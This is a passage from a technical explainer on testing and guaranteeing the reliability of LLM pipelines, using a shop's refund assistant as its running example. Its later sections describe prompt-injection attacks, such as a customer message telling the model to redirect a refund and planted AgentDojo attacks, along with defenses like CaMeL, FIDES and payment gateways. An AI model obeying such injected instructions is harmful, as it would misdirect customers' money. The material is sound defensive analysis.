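To remedy this, Airbnb ran a small set of inputs through the whole production path before every release. The set reflects real traffic but deliberately includes extra examples of rare languages, unusual input types and past incidents. The team also had to make its measurements steadier, because the grading model's scores varied by about 1% between runs on the same data and the team hoped to detect improvements of only 1% to 3%. Since more than half of the outputs were identical across candidate versions, the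 team stored each grade and reused it for identical outputs. This removes random variation from the comparison of those outputs, but a wrong grade is also reused until someone replaces it.

LlamaIndex's *Evaluation* guide, from the maker of a popular toolkit for RAG applications, suggests starting with end-to-end tests and examining individual components once failures have accumulated, because a team that starts with components may settle on models and settings before it knows what the application needs. This order depends on being able to trace a failed run back to a component.

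### Tracing a failure to a step

The most direct method is to replace one step's output with a correct one, rerun the steps that follow and see whether the failure disappears. Suppose the refund assistant fails on 100 of 1,000 test requests, and fails on the same 100 when the shop reruns them unchanged. For each failure, a member of staff prepares the correct label, policy passage, draft and rule-check result. The shop then tries one correction at a time. These counts are invented:

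| Corrected output | Failures repaired | Failures not repaired by an earlier correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 18 | 18 |
| Policy passage | 58 | 40 |
| Draft | 92 | 34 |
| Result of the rule check | 100 | 8 |

Retrieval is the largest source of failures when each failure is assigned to the earliest correction that repairs it, as in the last column. This method is better than the middle column's, which misleadingly makes drafting look far worse than retrieval. A correct draft repairs 92 failures because it also hides any mistakes in the label and the passage.

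A failed request to a language model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If 20% of the 100 failures would pass on an unchanged rerun, a correction that did nothing would seem to repair about 20 of them. The shop should therefore rerun each failure several times both with and without the correction, and compare the pass rates. If a request passes three times out of ten unchanged and nine times out of ten with the right passage, retrieval is a likely cause of the failure.

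The reruns take little effort, but preparing the correct outputs takes time. Some cases also have more than one correct output. For example, two passages may state the same refund rule, and the model may handle one of them better.

### Failures with more than one cause

Even the last column of the table can be wrong about which step caused a failure. Suppose the classifier's label was correct in all but the first 18 failures. The retriever had supplied the right passage in 25 of the 34 failures assigned to drafting, and the wrong one in the other nine. In those nine, the model wrote a bad draft even after staff supplied the right passage, so retrieval and drafting were both at fault.

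A perfect retriever alone would fix 40 failures and a perfect drafting step alone would fix 25, for a total of 65. Repairing both would fix 74, because another nine failures need both repairs. The combined gain can therefore exceed the sum of the separate gains, the opposite of what Levy and colleagues found for retrieval. If the shop wants a single number for each step, it can split the nine equally, assigning 44.5 failures to retrieval and 29.5 to drafting. For two steps, this matches the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. But the equal split is only a convention, and neither repair alone would fix any of the nine.

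In other cases, either of two repairs would be enough. The model might draft a refund of $140 where the policy allows $40, and a bug might let the draft past the $100 rule. Correcting either the draft or the rule check would prevent the improper payment. An experiment can't determine which step is to blame, because that depends on what the shop expects of each. If the rule exists to catch bad drafts, the shop should fix the rule check first and treat the drafting error as a separate problem.

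A pipeline may also fail because there is no agreed format between its components, even if none of them is faulty. If the model writes "18.50 USD" and the next step can read only "$18.50", each may have passed its own tests, and changing either one solves the problem.

### Automatic fault-finding

Preparing correct outputs by hand is impractical for thousands of failures, so researchers have tried to automate the search for causes. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the defective code, prompt or configuration file behind a reported problem. Error messages are often unhelpful because they tend to point to where the application calls the model, even if the mistake is elsewhere. In one application, asking "What can you do?" triggered a web search. This suggested a fault in the code that chose which agent should respond, but the cause was a missing prompt for describing the application.

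LIDL maps how the code, prompts and configuration files depend on one another, collects likely suspects, and asks a language model whether correcting each one would make the symptoms disappear. This resembles the replacement test, except that the model predicts the result instead of rerunning the application. On 146 real defects, LIDL's accuracy was about 19% higher than existing tools' for finding the right file and 22% higher for finding the right function or line, counting a success if the correct location was among its top three suggestions. Each search cost about 11 cents. However, finding these defects in an application's code and files is a different problem from finding the step at which a particular run went wrong.

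The evidence conflicts on whether a language model can judge individual steps. Chen and colleagues report that one can accurately estimate how well each step performed, and LLMSelector uses such estimates to choose models. In the table-lookup pipeline, the estimates showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at finding tasks even when the final answer was wrong. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no better than chance at judging which of two component outputs would lead to the better final result. It was right 49.5% of the time on average, and at most 54% on any of the five pipelines.

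The two models had different jobs and different information. LLMSelector's model saw the correct final answer and every step's input and output, and it is easy to check whether a step copied the right row from a table. GPT-4o had to predict how later steps would react to an output, with 20 examples to learn from. A newer model might do better, but it would still have to guess something that a rerun can measure. For the refund assistant, a model could name a suspect step for each of the 100 failures. For each one, staff would start by preparing only the corrected output needed to test that step.

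## How do guarantees about components combine into one about the pipeline?

Suppose the shop has tested each step of the refund assistant and has a bound on how often each one fails. To calculate a bound for the whole pipeline from these figures, it also needs to know whether each step's output is the kind of input the next step was tested on, and whether different steps tend to fail on the same requests.

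### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a promise about a component's outputs that holds only if its inputs meet a stated assumption. The shop's drafting guarantee, for example, is that the draft will agree with the policy if the request arrives with the right label and policy passage.

Two contracts fit together if the first step's guarantee implies the second step's assumption. A retriever guaranteed to return the applicable passage and nothing else fits the drafting contract. If the guarantee is only that the passage will be among five, the contracts don't fit, because drafting was never tested with four distracting passages. The shop would then have to improve the retriever or retest drafting under the weaker assumption.

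*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), an assumption and a guarantee, which a run satisfies if "A implies G" is true of that run. A run therefore satisfies the contract whenever the assumption fails. Suppose the contract for a drafting step assumes that the step receives the right passage. If the passage arrives on 90% of requests and the step fails on 2% of those, the contract holds on 98.2% of all requests. If the passage arrived on only 10% of requests and the step still failed on 2% of those, the contract would hold on 99.8%, although the step would be no better at drafting. A tester should therefore also report how often the assumption held.

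### When every step must succeed

Take three steps that succeed on 98%, 97% and 99% of requests, and suppose the pipeline succeeds exactly when all three do. Their failure rates are 2%, 3% and 1%. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, the pipeline fails on 6% of requests. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it fails on only 3%. Its success rate is therefore between 94% and 97%, however the failures are related. For n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

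max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If the steps fail independently, the pipeline's success rate is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 94.1%. This is close to the lower limit because rare, independent failures seldom coincide. A shop with a short, reliable pipeline can therefore use the lower limit, which doesn't assume independence, and underestimate the rate only slightly. In a long pipeline, the lower limit can be too low to be useful. For 50 steps that each succeed 98% of the time, the limits are 0% and 98%, and the rate under independence is 36%.

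The chain rule of probability gives the exact value:

P(all succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

Here S₁ means that the first step succeeds, and P(S₂ | S₁) is the second step's success rate on requests where the first succeeded. Suppose the retriever succeeds on 97% of all requests but on 98% of those with the right label, and drafting succeeds on 99.5% of requests where both earlier steps succeeded. The pipeline's success rate is then 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 95.6%.

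The difficulty is finding the conditional rates. The shop could run the pipeline 1,000 times and find that 980 runs pass the first step, 960 of those pass the second and 955 of those pass the third. But (980/1,000) × (960/980) × (955/960) is just 955/1,000, the share of runs that succeeded. The shop learns where runs failed, but it needs just as many end-to-end tests. The chain rule reduces that number only when the shop can reuse an earlier rate, such as one for a step that hasn't changed and still receives the same inputs.

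All of these formulas also need the contracts to cover everything the steps require of each other, including data formats.

### Three layers for an agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply contracts to agent safety in their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that no single guardrail can certify an agent, because the information it would need becomes available at three different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, offer water and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods.

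- The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer checks the plan against current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment, for example by stopping the robot when a resident enters the corridor.

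Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. The argument for exactly three layers depends on physical movement, and the refund assistant does little that resembles steering a robot arm. Separating checks on the request from checks on the shop's current records could still be useful for the assistant.

Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas, B1 to B4, for the probability that all three layers hold. They illustrate the formulas with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, and assume that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time and all three fail together 0.4% of the time.

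| Formula | Calculation | Result | Printed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Sum of the three success rates, minus 2 | 77.0% | Lower bound |
| B2 | B1 plus the three pairwise rates of joint failure | 83.0% | Lower bound |
| B3 | Full inclusion-exclusion | 82.6% | Exact |
| B4 | Chain rule, with assumed conditional rates | 85.7% | Exact |

B2 can't be a lower bound, since it exceeds the exact value in the next row. Write F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the three layers' failures. Inclusion-exclusion says that the probability of at least one failure is

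P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) − P(F₁F₂) − P(F₁F₃) − P(F₂F₃) + P(F₁F₂F₃)

B2 leaves out the last term, so it overstates safety by the probability that all three layers fail together, here 0.4 percentage points. B2 is therefore an upper bound, and anyone who treated it as a lower bound would certify the robot as safer than it is. The error grows when the layers share failures. Suppose the other two layers always fail when the user layer does, and otherwise never fail together. Each pair then fails together 5% of the time. The true figure is 87%, but B2 gives 92%, even though the operational layer alone succeeds only 90% of the time.

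A correct lower bound adds only two of the three pairwise rates. One layer's failures count in full, and each of the other two layers contributes at most the failures that don't overlap with the first layer's. In the printed example, this gives 81.0%.

The example has another inconsistency. B3 and B4 give different results, although both are exact formulas for the same probability. The stated rates of joint failure imply that the operational layer succeeds on 91.6% of plans that pass the user layer, not the 94% used in B4. Bensalem and colleagues call their inputs illustrative, but the mismatch affects one of their conclusions. They find that the chain rule certifies a success rate seven points higher than the 78.7% obtained by multiplying the three success rates. With consistent inputs, the gain is about four points.

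Bensalem and colleagues list three obstacles to estimating these quantities for real agents. The first is that each step in a run depends on earlier steps, so standard formulas for independent observations don't apply. This seems less serious when the tester counts complete runs. If the requests are a random sample and the agent always starts in the same state, the runs are independent even though the steps within them aren't. They are no longer independent if memory or records carry over from one run to the next. The second obstacle is that each layer's rate has a margin of error, and these margins accumulate. The third is that several layers may use the same language model, so a single weakness could make them fail together. The researchers therefore describe the bounds as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates.

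### Why a shared weakness hurts a checker

In a chain of steps that must all succeed, failures that coincide are good news, because two failures spoil only one request. For a checker, they are what lets a mistake through. If two components fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, then

- when both must succeed, P(failure) = f₁ + f₂ − P(both fail);
- when either can save the result, P(failure) = P(both fail).

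Suppose the refund assistant's drafting step makes an error in 5% of drafts and a second model checks every draft. In the shop's tests, the checker missed 10% of errors, so the shop calculates that 0.5% of drafts, or 50 in 10,000, will go out with an error. This is right only if the checker also misses 10% of the errors the drafter makes. If staff wrote the test errors, they may have chosen obvious ones, such as a refund larger than the purchase price. The drafter's own errors might be plausible misreadings of the policy that another model would accept. If the checker misses 40% of those, 200 faulty drafts in 10,000 will go out.

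*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes the same point formally. The checker accepts a particular wrong answer with probability α, which varies from one wrong answer to another, so a wrong answer passes k checks with average probability E[αᵏ]. If α is 10% for every error, two checks miss 1% of errors. If the checker instead always accepts 8% of the errors and accepts each of the rest about 2% of the time, one check still misses 10%, but two checks miss 8.04%, and no number of further checks brings this below 8%. The paper concludes that testers must measure the checker on the generator's own errors.

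Guarantees that rely on repetition often assume that errors are independent. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, ask a model the same question several times and have a judge model pick out a correct answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that all N attempts are wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments makes a wrong choice less likely as the number of judgments grows. Their experiments matched the formulas, but the judge was a synthetic one, a program that reversed each verdict independently with 25% probability. A majority vote of 17 such verdicts accepts a wrong answer only about 1.2% of the time. A real judge might instead accept the same 25% of wrong answers every time, in which case a majority vote of 17 would still accept 25%.

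### Do models make the same mistakes?

A model is a particularly weak check on its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every judge was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, after the results were adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

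Using a different model as the checker helps, but its errors are far from independent of the drafter's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The shop would also need to know how often two models are wrong together, which these figures don't measure. If a checker answers each question itself, gets wrong half of the questions the drafter got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the drafter on 60% of those, it will miss 30% of the drafter's errors.

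The correlation also limits how much voting among models can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. Similarly, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

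Researchers sometimes express this as an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates 1.6 votes for five models, based on how often they gave the same verdict, right or wrong. This can mislead, because five perfect models would always agree and so count as a single vote.

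Formulas like B2, which use only correlations between pairs of models, may still understate how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all miss 2.3%. However, the number of problems is small, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

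Some measurements are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, partly because the models differed in strictness. These low overlaps don't prove that the errors were independent, since two independent checkers that each err 20% of the time would share about 11% of their combined errors. In code review, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the problems reported by two reviewers overlapped by 52.2% when both used the same model and by 37% to 46% when they used different models.

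The benefit of a second model therefore varies a lot with the task, so the shop should measure it on its own drafts. At a 5% error rate, staff would have to grade about 2,000 drafts to find 100 real errors to test the checker on.

### How many tests a combined guarantee takes

Suppose the shop wants to show with 95% confidence that the pipeline fails on at most 1% of requests. This takes 299 runs without a failure, the same as for a single class of inputs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If one run fails, the shop needs 473 runs in total.

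The shop could instead test the five components separately and add up the results. If it splits the allowed 1% failure rate evenly, each component may fail on at most 0.2% of its inputs. The shop also has to split the 5% risk of error, because any of the five bounds might be wrong, so each bound needs 99% confidence. Each component must then pass n runs without a failure, where 0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n must be at least 2,301. A shop that split the failure rate but kept 95% confidence for each bound would stop at 1,497 runs, and its confidence in the combined claim could be as low as 75%.

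Adding separate bounds is wasteful because it allows for all five components being at their limits and getting lucky at once. The shop can avoid this by treating the tests jointly. If component i fails with probability fᵢ, the chance that all five pass n tests each is

(1 − f₁)ⁿ × … × (1 − f₅)ⁿ = Rⁿ

where R is the product of the five success rates. If the steps are independent, R is also the probability that every step succeeds in a pipeline run. The calculation is then the same as for end-to-end runs, and 299 tests of each component are enough.

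| Method | Runs of each component | Component runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end tests | 299 | 1,495 |
| Separate bounds, added together | 2,301 | 11,505 |
| Component tests, treated jointly | 299 | 1,495 |

The joint method requires that the steps are independent, that the pipeline succeeds whenever every step does, and that the test inputs match those each step receives in the pipeline. The shop can do without independence if it tests each step on inputs from runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded. The product of the steps' success rates on those inputs is then the pipeline's success rate, by the chain rule of probability. But collecting these inputs requires running the earlier steps, a requirement that also limits Hamlet's method.

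Joint testing therefore saves nothing the first time. It can save work when only the last step changes, because retesting that step takes just 299 new runs. A change to the classifier may alter what every later step receives, so retesting the classifier alone may not be enough. With separate bounds, retesting even the last step takes 2,301 runs, more than the 1,495 component runs in a fresh set of end-to-end tests. If the shop tests some components less than others, the smallest number of tests determines the joint bound, since all the unreliability might be in the least-tested component.

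### TRAQ: sets of answers

A pipeline guarantee is easier to obtain if each step can return several candidates. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, did this for answering questions from retrieved documents. They used conformal prediction, a method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For a retriever that should include the right passage 95% of the time, it works like this:

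1. Take 300 questions with a known relevant passage, and record a score for how poorly the retriever matched each passage to its question.
2. Sort the 300 scores from best to worst and use the 286th as the threshold (301 × 0.95, rounded up).
3. For a new question, keep every passage that scores at least as well as the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 300, its relevant passage is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking, so it falls among the first 286 at least 95% of the time.

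TRAQ treats the language model similarly. The model writes 30 answers for each passage TRAQ keeps, and TRAQ groups the answers that have the same meaning. A larger group suggests that the model is more confident in that answer, and TRAQ uses a second threshold to decide which groups to keep. The final output combines the kept groups from all the passages. It lacks a correct answer only if the retriever's set missed the right passage or the model's set missed a correct answer when given that passage. If each happens at most 5% of the time, the output contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. As with the lower limit for a chain of steps, this holds even if the two failures aren't independent.

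In tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on four question datasets, the combined sets usually contained a correct answer more often than guaranteed, because the models sometimes answered correctly from the wrong passage. TRAQ also searched for the best way to divide the permitted failures between the two steps, which made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the higher coverage levels.

The guarantee also requires the relevant passage to be among the retriever's top 20 and a correct answer to be among the model's 30. Li and colleagues kept only questions that met both conditions. If 80% of a shop's questions met them, a 90% guarantee for those questions would mean only 72% for all questions. Li and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it had at least a fairly modest word overlap with the reference answer.

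The bigger drawback for the refund assistant is the size of the sets. For 90% coverage with GPT-3.5, they contained between 5.9 and 12.6 different answers on average, depending on the dataset. TRAQ returned five names for a question about who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, including James Mason, who is a correct answer, and Judy Garland herself. A set that contains both "refund $18.50" and "no refund" doesn't settle a customer's claim. The shop could pay automatically only when the set has a single answer and send the other cases to staff. But the 90% is an average over all questions, and coverage could be lower for questions whose sets have a single answer.

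### MAKER: a vote at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer chain, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A single wrong move counts as failure, so a model that errs once in 1,000 moves has almost no chance of finishing.

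Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The call receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

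pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of completing the whole task:

| Lead required (k) | Votes wrong 1 time in 100 | Votes wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so such a long task is affordable. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves, then chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a lead of three. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

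By itself, one perfect run shows with 95% confidence only that MAKER's success rate is above 5%. The stronger evidence comes from the individual steps, and it depends on whether repeated votes make the same mistakes. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. But each run had only about ten errors, roughly one per 1,000 moves, so this check could have missed a fair amount of correlation between errors.

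The full run did show some correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened more often, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies. One move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning.

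A single step on which the model usually errs can break the guarantee. If the model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time and the right move otherwise, a vote that requires a lead of three chooses the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one abnormal step can make a long task fail. Towers of Hanoi also suits the method unusually well because the prompt supplies the strategy, each position has one correct move under it, and identical answers are easy to count.

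The refund assistant could vote on the classifier's label in the same way, which would correct occasional slips. Voting wouldn't help with a customer who wants a refund and also asks about a replacement. If the prompt leads the model to the wrong label for such messages, most of the votes will be wrong.

### Mixing tests with proofs

Engineers can prove that some components satisfy their contracts, so those components don't need a statistical guarantee. ScenicProver lets engineers combine proofs with simulation tests and with assumptions, such as a manufacturer's specification. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and another with probability at least p₂ at confidence c₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ × c₂. This calculation requires the evidence for the two contracts to be independent, but it allows their failures to be correlated.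 A proof counts as probability 1 at full confidence, so including one doesn't lower the combined probability or confidence.

Vin and colleagues combined guarantees about the sensors in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The team assumed that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. A proof of this covered 35% of driving conditions, and the team spent all its simulation time on the rest.

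After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, proofs and assumptions covered 53% of conditions and raised the guarantee from 99.61% to 99.81%. In both examples, the upper bound on the failure rate fell by roughly the share of conditions that didn't need testing. These results are for simplified systems in simulation, and they depend on the accuracy of the sensor specifications.

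Writing the proofs may no longer be much of an obstacle. The team spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A separate program, the proof assistant Lean, checks every proof, so an error by the AI can't lead to a false guarantee.

If a proof showed that the refund assistant's rule check and payment tool always satisfy their contracts, three components would be left to test. With separate bounds, each would need 1,227 runs without a failure, down from 2,301. The drafting step would still need tests because it has no formal specification for Lean to check a proof against.

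## What can be guaranteed when the model is not trusted?

The shop can limit what a wrong draft from the refund assistant does, even though it can't prove that the drafts are right. It can make every refund pass through ordinary code, then prove that code correct or test it thoroughly.

### A payment gateway

Suppose the shop moves the assistant's $100 rule into a payment gateway, a small program that alone holds the password for the payment service:

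```
pay(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > 100: reject
    otherwise: send the payment
```

The gateway guarantees that no single payment through it exceeds $100. Unlike the drafting guarantee, this one covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on the mix of customers' requests. It also still holds if the model, prompt or retriever is replaced.

The guarantee depends on two conditions outside the gateway. First, every payment has to go through the gateway, so the limit fails if the assistant can also issue gift cards without going through it. Second, the payment service has to interpret the amount the same way the gateway does. If the gateway approves "100" as dollars but the service treats it as pounds, the customer gets more than $100.

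The guarantee doesn't cover whether the customer deserves the payment, so a $40 refund for an undamaged kettle passes. It also doesn't limit the total, and 50 payments of $90 come to $4,500. To limit totals, the gateway has to keep a record of past refunds. It could then reject a refund that takes an order's refunds above the price paid, or the day's refunds above $2,000. It has to check and update the total in one operation, or two requests that arrive together could both pass. With a correct daily limit, the assistant can't pay out more than $2,000 a day, whatever the model writes.

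### Separating instructions from data

A cap limits the size of a payment but not the reason for it. A customer's message might contain a sentence telling the model to send the refund to another account. An ordinary assistant puts the shop's instructions and the customer's words in the same prompt, and the model may follow either. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a member of staff tells an assistant of this kind to handle the refund request in ticket 812:

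1. A planning model reads the instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, finds out whether the customer reports damage, looks up the order and, if there is damage, refunds the price.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the ticket's text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
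3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns a value such as "damaged: yes". Instructions hidden in the ticket can change that value, but they can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. The shop's policy could require the amount and the destination to come from its own order records.

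A value computed from labelled data must carry labels too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

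*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee to mean that the sequence of tool calls follows a plan that depends only on trusted information, and that every call satisfies the policy. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the plan but can't create a new one. The guarantee assumes that the person giving the instruction is trustworthy, so if customers talk to the assistant directly, the shop has to supply the instruction and treat their messages as untrusted data. A customer who lies about a crack can still get a refund, because "damaged: yes" selects a legitimate branch.

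In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separate what the plan contributes from what the policy contributes. They examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the task would not normally include, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, a legitimate plan could serve the attacker's purpose, and only a policy could reliably prevent that.

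CaMeL has no formal proof, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which its interpreter loses track of a label. They built a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its labels follow the rules. The attack succeeded against their agent in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, the agent was allowed to mark the file as trusted, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels record where a bill came from but can't show whether it is genuine. A policy against making payments based on files would have stopped the attack, but it would also have made the task impossible. The shop would face the same choice if a customer's card had expired and they asked for the refund on a new one.

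### Tasks completed and cost

Most evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office accounts, with attacks planted in the data. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a 30% success rate for CaMeL, less than half that of an undefended agent.

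Both papers propose designs that compete with CaMeL, and some of CaMeL's failures may come from how testers ran it. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but didn't finish the task. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often after returning raw material such as the contents of a bill. A better planning model might have continued.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how separation alone, without policies, affects task success on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Policies reduce success further. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL's success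 rate was 66.7% without policies and 37.5% with them. Both figures are very uncertain because the tests included only 16 different tasks.

The loss also depends on the kind of task. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 75.0% of AgentDojo's office tasks, and FIDES with its policies completed 59.0%. In banking, the figures were 98.8% and 52.5%. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right actions depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. Refunds follow much the same steps each time, so they should suit this design better than most banking tasks.

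Separation also uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to enforced limits. In practice, an agent without them often has to ask a person to approve each consequential action. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, that takes one decision where approving each action would take ten. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

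| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels; a person approves only what the policy would block | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia without any approvals completed about as many tasks as an agent with no restrictions (72.7% against 72.3%), but this requires a good enough planning model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. Prudentia also cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as the simple agent with labels, though never much more than six cents. The study assumes that people always make the right decision. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without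 reading, which is a good reason to prefer designs that need few approvals.

Some recent models resist these attacks without any such design. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5's true rate for attacks like the benchmark's could still be as high as 0.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), nearly all benchmark attacks are fixed texts from simple recipes, while a real attacker can adapt. An enforced limit also covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. The gateway may be enough protection for an assistant that can only refund up to $100 to the card used for the order. An assistant that can also read staff email would benefit more from separation.

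### Rules about a whole run

CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, but the shop may want rules about the order of events, or about something that must eventually happen. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, and a standard tool called a model checker examines every path through them. Two rules for the refund assistant might be:

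- AG(pay ⇒ identity_checked): at every point on every path, a payment happens only after an identity check.
- AF(customer_answered): on every path, the customer eventually gets an answer.

If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the program before the shop has paid for any tool calls. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also checks only one program at a time. A customer who sends ten messages starts ten runs, so the gateway still has to enforce the limit on totals across runs.

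### When secure parts are connected

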